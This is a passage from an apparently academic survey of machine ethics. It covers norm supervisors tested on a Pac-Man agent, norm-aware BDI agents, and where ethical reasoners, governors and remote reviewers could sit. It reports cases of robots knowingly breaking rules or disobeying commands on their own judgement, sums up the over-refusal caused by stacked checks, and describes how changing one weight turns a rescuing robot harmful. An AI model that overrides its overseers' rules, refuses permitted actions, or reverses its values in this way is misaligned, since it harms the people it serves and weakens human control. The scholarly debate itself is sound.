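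They played 1,000 games with each set of norms. The policy in the table had learned to eat scared ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Do not eat ghosts or enter the cells with power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Do not eat ghosts or enter the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

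The ban on eating ghosts hardly affected how often Pac-Man won, and most of the lost points were points for ghosts. The bans on entering cells hurt performance far more. In the last row, Pac-Man could not win because some of the food was in the forbidden areas. In the row above, it could reach all the food but often got stuck. The policy had learned without the ban, so it kept recommending a move towards a power pellet. The supervisor removed that move each time, and the next best option was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man then waited until the situation changed or a ghost ate it.

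A supervisor outside the policy can veto a bad action without helping the agent find a good plan. Neufeld and colleagues suggest learning ethical and goal-directed behaviour together. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the same supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, analysed and improved the training techniques. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, instead trained the agent to minimise penalties for violating norms.

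The supervisor could also miss a violation that it could not detect from the information it had. In one game, Pac-Man and a ghost entered a cell containing a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, but the pellet scared it just before the two collided, so Pac-Man ate the ghost.

### In the rules of an organisation

Several agents, such as the robots in a care home, can belong to an organisation with its own norms. JaCaMo, a platform that adds an organisation to agents written in Jason, sends an agent an event when the agent acquires a new obligation. According to *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, JaCaMo gives the agent no way to reason about whether to comply.

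Winikoff and colleagues supply such reasoning without modifying the programming language. For each norm, they specify who it applies to, what it requires or forbids, when it applies and what happens if it is broken. For example, a passenger must have a valid ticket when riding public transport or pay a fine. They turn the norm into a goal with three plans: ride without a ticket, buy a ticket, or do nothing because the norm does not apply. They link this goal to the agent's plan for using public transport.

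The agent compares the consequences of each plan. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and there is a 4% chance of a €50 fine. Riding without a ticket costs €2 on average, so an agent that considered only money would not buy one. Winikoff and colleagues also include the loss of reputation from breaking the norm and the contribution to the public good from paying, without converting them into one number. The developer supplies the preferences the agent needs to choose between these consequences. The norm can also affect an earlier choice, because the cost of the ticket may lead the agent to walk instead.

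A care home might require robots to notify a nurse before entering a bathroom. A robot that reasoned as Winikoff and colleagues propose could knowingly break this rule in an emergency and accept the consequences. A governor would instead remove the forbidden option of entering without notifying a nurse.

Some prohibitions are hard to add this way. To avoid being on a train without a ticket, an agent has to predict which of its plans would lead to that situation, and BDI platforms do not provide such predictions. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the situation, here boarding without a ticket. This substitute often works, though it is not strictly the same norm.

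### In design, human review and regulation

Designers can settle some ethical questions without giving the robot a reasoner. A robot with only a thermal camera cannot record the details of the woman's face, whatever its arbiter decides. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (2021) treats robots as socio-technical systems, so it covers the ethics of the people who design and use them as well as the ethical systems built into them.

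People can also review a robot's behaviour before and after it goes into service. Nallur and colleagues disagree about whether artificial moral agents already exist, but they agree that testing, consulting stakeholders and monitoring systems after deployment are currently essential, because a machine may fail to recognise that an ethical principle applies. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) places responsibility for a robot's behaviour on humans and calls for a governance and regulatory framework.

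Regulators could also supply the rules that a robot's built-in ethical reasoning applies. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes that the law require AI systems to include ethics modules issued by a central authority. The modules would work like device drivers, the software a computer needs to operate a printer or a camera. A robot that gave tax advice and drove on roads would need modules for the local tax code and traffic rules. Without the traffic module, its ability to drive would switch off automatically.

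### One action in three placements

Suppose the robot outside the bathroom proposes to look in with its thermal camera. The table compares an ethical reasoner in the robot's deliberation, an on-board supervisor like the one for Pac-Man, and a person at the care company who reviews requests remotely.

| | In deliberation | On-board supervisor | Remote reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information it has | The robot's beliefs, goals and plans, including why it wants to look | The available actions and the facts that designers pass to it | What the robot sends, plus anything the reviewer knows about the woman |
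| Whether it can propose alternatives | Yes, such as knocking first | Usually only from the list it receives | Yes, including asking a neighbour to go round |
| How long it takes | Part of each reasoning cycle, and longer if the robot simulates outcomes | About a millisecond on average in Pac-Man | Probably minutes |
| What happens if it fails | The robot may choose badly or not at all | The robot looks unchecked or cannot look, depending on the default | The robot waits, unless it has a time limit |
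| Who can inspect or change it | Developers with access to the agent's program | Anyone with access to the norms, without retraining the robot | The care company, by changing its instructions to staff |

The Pac-Man timings come from a laptop running a small set of rules. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. When every move broke a norm, finding the least bad one took 45.6 milliseconds on average. A robot in a home would need more rules and would also have to interpret its sensor data.

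The best default after a failure depends on which mistake is worse. A weapon should normally hold its fire if its governor stops working. In the earlier bathroom calculation, the robot would lose an average of 20 points by waiting out the hour (a 20% chance of losing 100) and 5 points by taking a thermal glance, so by these numbers it should look if its supervisor fails.

The same numbers limit how long it should wait for the reviewer. If the harm builds up evenly over the hour, each minute of waiting adds 0.2 × 100/60 = 0.33 points of harm on average. Asking the reviewer saves at most 5 points, by avoiding an unnecessary glance, so it is not worthwhile if the answer is likely to take more than 15 minutes.

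### Different reasoners in different places

An agent with several ethical reasoners can run some on board and others elsewhere. A safety reasoner that stops the robot from bumping into someone has to run on board, because there is no time to consult a remote system. A legal check on whether the robot may send a thermal image to the daughter can run on the care company's server, because sending the image is not urgent. If the connection drops, the robot can still avoid collisions and keep the image until the server responds.

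The University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* divides ethical reasoning into fast and slow parts, and lets the robot's rules change over time. When a child runs into the road, the robot follows simple rules. Afterwards, reflection and feedback from people may show that the response was wrong, and the robot learns a better rule. The robot has to explain its decision so that people can give useful feedback.

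Placement can act as a combination rule even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a safety reasoner helps the robot form its plans and a privacy reasoner sits in a governor that can veto them. The governor can block looking in even if the safety reasoner scores it very highly, so privacy has priority over safety in every conflict over whether to look. If the designers swapped the two reasoners, the safety reasoner could veto a dangerous plan but could not make the robot look in when the privacy reasoner had selected waiting.

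Each extra check can also block acceptable actions. If three independent checks each wrongly refuse 5% of them, the system refuses 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. Designers can reduce this by sending each action only to the relevant checks, but they then have to identify those checks in advance.

Designers of agents based on large language models can divide the work similarly. Training can give the model values that influence its choices at every step, and a separate filter can screen requests, answers, or commands that the agent is about to run. The model can use the whole conversation and suggest a safer way to do a task, but changing its values may require more training. The operator can update the filter separately, but the filter may receive too little of the conversation to identify the reason for a command. If the filter and the agent use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes.

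## Arguments for and against embedding ethical reasoning

Designers have to decide whether a robot should have ethical reasoning before they decide where that reasoning should run. Some objections are to machines reasoning about ethics at all, while others are only to embedding that reasoning in the robot. To tell them apart, we can ask whether an objection would still apply if the bathroom robot's ethical reasoner ran on a server at the care company and the robot had to consult the server before acting. If it would, the objection is to machine ethics in general rather than to embedding.

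The test also applies to the arguments in favour. Some support ethical reasoning while the robot is in use, whether the reasoning runs on board or elsewhere, and others show that it has to run on board.

### Choices that designers cannot foresee

Dennis and Fisher's case for explicit ethical reasoning depends on the limits of foresight:

1. In a changing and uncertain environment, designers cannot work out in advance what the ethical choice would be in every situation.
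2. The robot will meet some of the situations they missed, and it will have to act.
3. The robot therefore has to make some ethical decisions while it is running.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz supports the first premise with invented but plausible accidents. In one, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, which starts moving, and the frightened cat sprains its ankle leaping off. In another, a warehouse worker tries to dash past a delivery robot and is injured running into it, because a safety feature made the robot stop when it detected someone nearby.

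These accidents show that designers miss things, but not that the robots needed ethical reasoning. A weight sensor and a rule against starting with something on top of the robot would have protected the cat. Without that sensor, an ethical reasoner could not have detected the cat.

The second premise is also open to doubt, because designers can keep a robot out of situations they don't understand. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) prefer this solution in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but this does no harm because it can only play Go. By the same reasoning, a robot should not work in a private home if nobody can predict what it will do there.

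*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies by eight researchers to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Adam Poulsen argues that a global shortage of caregivers will make ethical robots necessary in healthcare. He proposes giving them "limited moral freedom" to make ethical decisions only in situations that their designers have specified. A care robot could adapt to what each patient values, such as company or privacy. A surgical robot should have no such freedom, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient.

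Poulsen's limit makes the robot easier to control, but part of the original argument no longer applies. A robot that may reason only in situations its designers listed cannot use ethical reasoning in the ones they missed.

Designers also need foresight to write an ethical encoding. The smart home's developers had foreseen a fire at night but did not notice that their rules would keep the residents inside. Explicit reasoning reduces the number of situations that designers have to list, but they still have to predict what their rules will imply in the situations they don't list.

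### Choices with nobody to ask

A person could decide the unforeseen cases, but one is not always within reach. Scheutz describes a robot that cares for a largely immobile patient at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has determined that the drug would be safe, but the wireless connection is down, so it must either break the rule or leave the patient to suffer needlessly.

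The argument from such cases goes as follows:

1. Some choices cannot wait for a person, because there is no time or no connection.
2. Doing nothing is one of the options, and it can be the harmful one.
3. Without ethical reasoning on board, the robot will choose without considering who gets hurt.
4. A robot that may face such choices should therefore carry its own ethical reasoning.

This argument supports embedding in particular, since the robot could not reach the care company's server either.

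The first premise is hard to dispute for cars. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point out that a self-driving car has no time to bring a person into the decision in an emergency. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 70 metres during a five-second consultation. Ben Byford, another contributor to the joint reply, adds that people in a self-driving car may not stay alert, so it may be safer never to hand control back to them at short notice.

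The third premise is weaker. The care robot's designers could add an exception to its rule: if the supervisor has not answered within 20 minutes and the dose is on an approved list, give the dose. The robot would then relieve the patient's pain without reasoning about ethics, because its designers had already done so. Scheutz could reply that some later case will fall outside every exception, but that repeats the argument from foresight. Lack of time determines where any ethical reasoning must run, but whether the robot needs such reasoning depends on how much its designers can settle beforehand.

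Many machines used in serious situations leave time for a person to step in. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. It passes the estimate to the operator, who decides what to do. Formosa and Ryan agree that Corti needs no ethical reasoning, since it only advises.

The Andersons, who built GenEth and also took part in the joint reply, want people to stay involved when there is no agreement on the ethics of a decision. This is sensible for a choice about medicine that can wait an hour. But a disputed decision can also be urgent, as when a car must hit one of two people, so there may be no time for a person's judgement in the cases that most need it.

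### What a veto leaves undone

The simplest form of ethical control is a list of forbidden actions. Scheutz follows this idea through a series of repairs, each of which leads to a new problem:

1. The robot checks its chosen action against the list and refrains if the action is on it. But it may then do nothing, which can also be wrong.
2. The designers add inaction to the list where appropriate, and the robot picks the best permitted action. But sometimes every action is on the list.
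3. In that case, the robot picks the action with the highest utility. But its utilities may measure speed or battery use, which do not show which action is the least harmful.
4. The designers add moral costs to the utilities. But ordinary costs can then outweigh moral ones.

To illustrate the last problem, Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a severely wounded person. It can carry the person to hospital or call for help and wait. If a life counts as 100 and carrying the person raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, carrying them is worth 20 on average. The robot therefore carries the person if the energy for the journey costs 5, but waits if it costs 30. Most people would say the price of electricity should not determine the choice.

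Scheutz concludes that robots need explicit representations of norms, principles and values, built deeply into the system that chooses their actions. The series shows that a veto alone is not enough, but some systems that run beside the main controller, such as Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer and the Pac-Man supervisor, already do more than veto. So the argument counts against governors that can only veto, but it leaves open several places in the architecture where ethical reasoning could go.

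Scheutz does not have a finished alternative either. He wants robots to resolve dilemmas much as people do, by weighing principles and being able to justify breaking a rule, but he acknowledges that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of. The unsolved problems he lists include how a robot could detect that a situation raises an ethical question and how it could reach a sound decision within a time limit. In his group's studies of human-robot teams, however, people were willing to accept a robot that disobeyed a command for the sake of the team's goal, as long as it justified doing so.

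### Whether safety engineering is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work in hospitals and homes. They object to robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time and that are supposed to go beyond safety and security. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Machine ethicists want robots to reason about ethics mainly so that the robots will not harm people.
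2. Engineers already prevent machines from harming people by adding safety features and restricting where people use them.
3. The other reasons that machine ethicists give are not good enough either.
4. Until they find better ones, nobody should sell robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills.

For the second premise, they cite lift doors with sensors, lawnmowers with guards, and the practice of keeping chainsaws out of day-care centres, all of which prevent harm without giving the machine ethical reasoning.

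Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. A robot that only avoids causing harm will not pull someone out of a river. A robot that allocates scarce medicine has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. And a robot designed only for safety might insist that a patient take a medicine the patient has refused, because it gives no weight to autonomy. In their view, a robot needs ethical reasoning if it faces cases like these and handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

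The rescue case is the least convincing, because engineers could build a river-rescue robot as an ordinary safety device. The conflict between patients is a stronger case, because any program that allocates medicine gives some patients priority over others, and somebody has to justify that priority. But a hospital could set the priorities in a written protocol, and the robot could follow it as an implicit ethical agent. The decision therefore needs ethical judgement, but the hospital can exercise it beforehand.

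The case of a patient who refuses medicine best supports Formosa and Ryan's position. The right response depends on what the medicine is for, what happens if the patient misses a dose, and whether the patient understands the risk. A protocol that covered every combination of these factors would be very long. The two sides seem to disagree less about the value of safety than about how many ethical choices people can settle in advance.

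Formosa and Ryan also disagree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins about using the word "moral" for machines. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They classify it as a very simple moral agent. An engineer could write almost the same program to "minimise casualties" and call it a safety feature. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the label matters because the word "moral" encourages people to believe that the robot cares about them. They suspect that this belief could help a company sell robots.

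Fabio Fossa shares van Wynsberghe and Robbins's concern about language but thinks they underestimate what automation involves. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, then giving it to an autonomous machine delegates a moral role, whether or not anybody calls the machine moral. A robot that decides when to look in on a patient takes over a task of this kind, unlike a therapy dog, which is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's example of something that works in a sensitive setting without a moral role.

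### Trust, misuse and moral expertise

Some machine ethicists argue that ethical reasoning would increase public trust in robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find this inconsistent with the argument from complexity, because people would have to trust machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. They are right that unpredictability is a poor basis for trust, but a robot can be unpredictable in some respects and reliable in others. Even if nobody knows which plan a robot will choose, engineers may be able to prove that it will never choose one that puts a person in greater danger than the alternative would. Such a proof gives people a reason to trust an ethical reasoner that engineers have verified, but not one they haven't.

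Another argument for ethical robots is that they could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They describe a woman who has had a few drinks at home and tries to escape from a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine will not start. The example shows how a machine can restrict someone's freedom at the wrong moment. But a breathalyser lock is the sort of safety feature they recommend elsewhere, and it traps the woman because it checks only for alcohol. An ethical reasoner might let her drive, but only if it had some evidence of the violence and its designers had given enough weight to escape from danger.

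Some writers claim that robots could be better moral reasoners than people, because robots do not get tired or favour their friends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that consistency is only valuable if people already know what is right, since a robot can be consistently wrong. This is a serious problem for claims about general moral expertise, but less so for narrow claims, such as the claim that a robot would follow an agreed ban on attacking civilians more reliably than a frightened soldier.

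The last reason is that building ethical machines would teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because emotion and irrelevant details of a situation influence human moral judgement, while machines mostly implement ethical theories. Winfield, who also contributed to the joint reply, sees scientific understanding as the main purpose of the research. He wants to find out what a machine needs to behave ethically in experiments, and he remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. His position is compatible with a ban on sales, which would not restrict academic research.

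The ban has a loophole because it applies only to robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. A manufacturer could comply by deleting the claim from its advertisements and leaving the software unchanged.

### Decisions that nobody makes

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI system makes accurate moral decisions, and argues that delegating certain decisions to it would still be wrong:

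1. Some decisions should be moral actions, which only a moral agent can perform.
2. Existing AI systems are not moral agents. They lack the mental states that intentional action requires, and they have only minimal moral competence.
3. Delegating such a decision to an AI system therefore replaces a moral action with mere behaviour.
4. When the stakes are high, this is wrong.

In Semler's example, an executive named Camilla has to make one of two employees redundant and has no time to decide which. Company policy allows her to delegate the decision, so she could flip a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. The coin is unreliable. The assistant and the AI system would both choose the right person and give the right reasons, but only the assistant is a moral agent.

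Suppose the decision goes against an employee, Fabiana, who believes it was a mistake. If the assistant chose her, she can claim that he wronged her and demand an apology. If the AI system chose her, she was harmed, but the system cannot have wronged her, any more than the wind wrongs someone it knocks over.

It may seem better for Fabiana to be only harmed than to be both harmed and wronged. Semler replies that a right to fair treatment means little if nobody can respect or violate it. If the company went bankrupt, Fabiana would lose her job without anyone disregarding her rights. But Camilla deliberately has her dismissed by a process that cannot take those rights into account.

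A harder objection is that Camilla wrongs Fabiana by delegating the decision. Semler answers that this identifies a different wrong, because Fabiana's complaint is about losing her job unfairly, not about the use of software. The answer is plausible if Camilla simply accepts the result. If she has to check the reasons and sign the dismissal, it is less clear why Fabiana could not hold her responsible for the dismissal itself.

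Delegating moral decisions to machines may also harm the people who delegate them. Semler argues that if people left all their moral decisions to accurate AI systems, moral action would become rare, and people would lose the practice they need to make difficult decisions well. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise the same worry about moral skills. Formosa and Ryan accept it as a reason for caution, especially in care work, but point out that a single ethical robot in a laboratory would not damage anyone's skills.

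Semler allows exceptions. Using an AI calendar to schedule meetings is harmless even if it has to decide whose meeting takes priority. The person affected can also waive the right to a decision by a moral agent. The woman in the bathroom could tell her robot in advance that it may decide whether to look in. Semler would require people to keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons, whose potential victims have not consented.

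This argument is an objection to machine ethics in general, since moving the robot's reasoner to the company's server would not answer it. The server is not a moral agent either. A remote human reviewer would meet the objection. Removing the ethical reasoner and letting the robot act on its own would not, because the robot would still determine whether somebody looks in and would be no more of a moral agent than before. The argument is best understood as a case against giving robots certain decisions, and it offers little guidance on how to program a robot once people have given it such a decision.

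Legal responsibility is easier to assign than moral responsibility. Formosa and Ryan suggest that regulation can assign it, for example by requiring everyone who uses a self-driving car to have insurance. They compare robots to dogs, whose owners may be held responsible for what the dogs do even though they don't fully control them. They acknowledge that insurance will not satisfy some people, who will still want to see an individual punished. The Andersons want designers and builders to be blamed, and they see it as an advantage that the machine itself cannot be blameworthy.

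### Turning an ethical robot to harm

Vanderelst and Winfield made an objection that applies more directly to embedding. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, they argued that a robot able to act ethically is easy to turn into one that does harm:

1. To help people, a robot has to predict which of its actions would help them and which would hurt them.
2. The same predictions allow it to choose the actions that hurt them.
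3. Switching from one to the other takes only a small change in how the robot values outcomes.
4. Building ethical robots therefore also makes it easier to build harmful ones.

They supported this with three experiments in which a robot could influence how well a person did in a simple game of choice. The original robot helped the person win. After small changes to its program, the robot competed with the person for its own benefit, or worked against the person.

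Changing a single weight may be enough to reverse a robot's behaviour, as the invented weights for Winfield's consequence engine show. The robot went to the rescue because intercepting the person scored 10.5 and carrying on scored 7. If somebody changes the weight on the person's distance to the hole from 10 to −10, intercepting scores −10 + 0.5 = −9.5 and carrying on still scores 7. The robot now lets the person fall, although its simulator, sensors and list of options are the same.

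The second premise is also true of robots with no ethical reasoning. A delivery robot that predicts collisions to avoid them could also use its predictions to cause them. An ethical robot also has information about what people want, fear and value, which would make deliberate harm more effective.

Moving the reasoner to a server would help against some attackers. The robot's owner could no longer change the reasoner's weights, and the company would have one program to protect instead of thousands of copies. But someone who broke into the server could change every robot at once, and neither arrangement would stop a manufacturer that wanted to build a harmful robot. This is why Vanderelst and Winfield called for regulation, but they did not conclude that researchers should stop building ethical robots.

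Between them, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, and Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, warn that ethical machines may fail, impose some people's values on others, and weaken people's responsibility. All of these could also happen with a reasoner on a server, but embedding makes failures harder to catch because the robot acts before anybody outside it has seen the decision. Failures are also slower to correct if engineers have to update each robot separately.

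### What changes with several reasoners

The risk of imposing values is a version of an old objection, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins attribute to the philosopher Ryan Tonkens. The objection is that machine ethics cannot succeed, because programming an ethical machine requires choosing an ethical theory and people will never all agree on one. Supporters of machine ethics often accept that people will never all agree. For example, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* starts from the premise that no ethical theory is widely accepted.

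Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on many moral questions, for example that killing for fun is wrong, and that some professions have a broad consensus on their principles. People also have to act despite their disagreements, and so will cars. Designers can further address disagreement by giving an agent several reasoners, since they then do not have to choose one theory, and Kantians and utilitarians can both find their views represented.

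This answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to decide which theories or stakeholders to include, and set the weights, priorities or vetoes that combine them. In the bathroom case, multiplying one theory's scores by ten changed the robot's choice without any change to the three theories. People who would object to a manufacturer choosing utilitarianism for their home might object just as strongly to it choosing a multiplier, if they knew about it.

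Formosa and Ryan mention users, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for choosing a machine's ethical settings. Each suits some decisions better than others. A person who lives with a robot has a strong claim to set the weight it gives to her own privacy. A car buyer has no comparable claim to set the weight on pedestrians' lives, because a low weight would benefit the buyer and put the pedestrians at risk. An agent with separate modules could let different people control different weights, which would be difficult if a single score combined everything, but somebody would have to decide who controls which weight.

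A second reasoner can also catch harmful actions that the first one misses, but it may block more harmless ones. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A reasoner that misses 10% of harmful actions lets 2 through. If a second, independent reasoner with the same error rate can also veto actions, only 0.2 get through on average. But if each reasoner also wrongly blocks 5% of the 980 harmless actions, the number blocked rises from 49 to about 96. The second reasoner therefore prevents 1.8 more harmful actions and blocks about 47 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the harmful actions are shootings and blocking the harmless ones only causes delays, but not if the blocked actions include rescues.

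The second reasoner can also introduce errors that a single reasoner could not make. When the Jason framework's arbiter missed the thermal camera, for example, the fault was in how the two reasoners communicated, not in either reasoner itself.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If one company supplies the privacy reasoner, another supplies the arbiter and the care home sets the weights, each can blame the others after an accident. Investigators could use a log of every module's report to find which one changed the outcome, but they would still have to decide whether to blame the supplier of the module that produced a bad report or the person who gave that report too much weight.

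Giving an agent several ethical reasoners does not answer Semler's objection, because combining programs that are not moral agents does not produce a moral agent. Nor will it persuade anyone who thinks that safety engineering is enough, since the advantages of having several reasoners matter only to people who have already decided that the machine should reason about ethics.

### A position that four researchers could share

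In 2023, Vivek Nallur, Louise Dennis, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu tried to find out how much they had in common. They assume that a machine sometimes has to choose between several possible actions, and ask how it could do so in an ethically informed way. They explicitly leave aside whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, so they do not answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

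Nallur wants the agent to hedge by using several kinds of ethical reasoning. Engineers could then replace one technique with a better one without rebuilding everything around it. The agent could also break a rule for someone's benefit, as people sometimes do in healthcare. He recognises that an agent able to ignore one method of reasoning could ignore them all, and accepts this as a trade-off for coming closer to human decision-making.

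When principles conflict, Nallur's agent follows the one that the people directly affected prefer for that kind of case. His example is a telepresence robot, which lets relatives and carers see and talk to an elderly person by video. If a carer wants to see a patient in the bedroom, the carer's need for access conflicts with the patient's privacy. Nallur reports that carers and medical experts, in conversations with his group, pointed to measurable facts about the case that decide which value comes first. The agent could store these preferences and look them up. This gives an answer when preferences exist and agree. If the patient and the carer prefer different principles, the agent still needs a rule for choosing between them.

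Bringsjord and Govindarajulu begin from the danger of machines that are powerful, autonomous and intelligent. Their solution has four steps:

1. Choose a formal ethical theory, or several, and a code of conduct that fits the machine's work.
2. Automate reasoning with it, using a theorem prover.
3. Put this reasoning in the operating system's ethical substrate, where hackers cannot get around it either.
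4. Install the result in a machine.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu imagine a freight yard run by robots that follow the principle of double effect. A runaway train is about to destroy five robots, and a robot at the switch can divert the train so that it destroys only one. The robot flips the switch and can prove that the principle permits this. They argue that machine learning alone could never produce such an agent, because ethical principles are statements that somebody has to express in logic and apply to facts that no past data contain.

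Dennis treats the choice of method as partly an engineering problem. In some environments, every decision may need rigorous ethical reasoning of the kind Bringsjord and Govindarajulu propose. In others, a governor with transparent rules may be enough, and in some applications even a learned system may suffice. She wants evidence that the chosen method works, but researchers have only small, improvised sets of test cases for comparing systems.

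All four agree on several points:

- People cannot hand over their own moral responsibility for the machines they design.
- They would be extremely wary of giving machines the autonomy to make life-and-death decisions in battle, given the present state of machine ethics.
- Programmers can formalise and implement ethical reasoning well enough for many applications, even if no single ideal formalisation exists.
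- Most current applications whose decisions have ethical effects should use such formal methods, together with testing and monitoring.

Their most abstract disagreement is about whether artificial moral agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu claim to have a theorem showing that they do. They define an agent as anything that maps perceptions to actions, and count any such agent that can carry out the four steps as a moral one. Nallur and Dennis accept that the theorem follows from these definitions, but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. Semler requires a moral agent to have mental states and moral understanding, and concludes that existing systems are not moral agents. Because these researchers use different definitions, they could all be right about what the machines can do.

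The disagreement about the first of the four steps, choosing an ethical theory, has more practical consequences. Nallur objects that real problems usually involve more than one ethical principle, so a method that begins by choosing a theory leaves out much of the difficulty. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu allow for several theories in principle, and they are studying Nallur's work as a possible way around the inconsistencies between theories. They look forward to a time when only formally verified AI systems may take actions with ethical effects. Nallur, however, suggests that there may never be a deterministic way to choose between formal ethical principles in real situations. If there isn't, engineers could verify that a system follows its stakeholders' preferences but could not prove that it had chosen the right principle.
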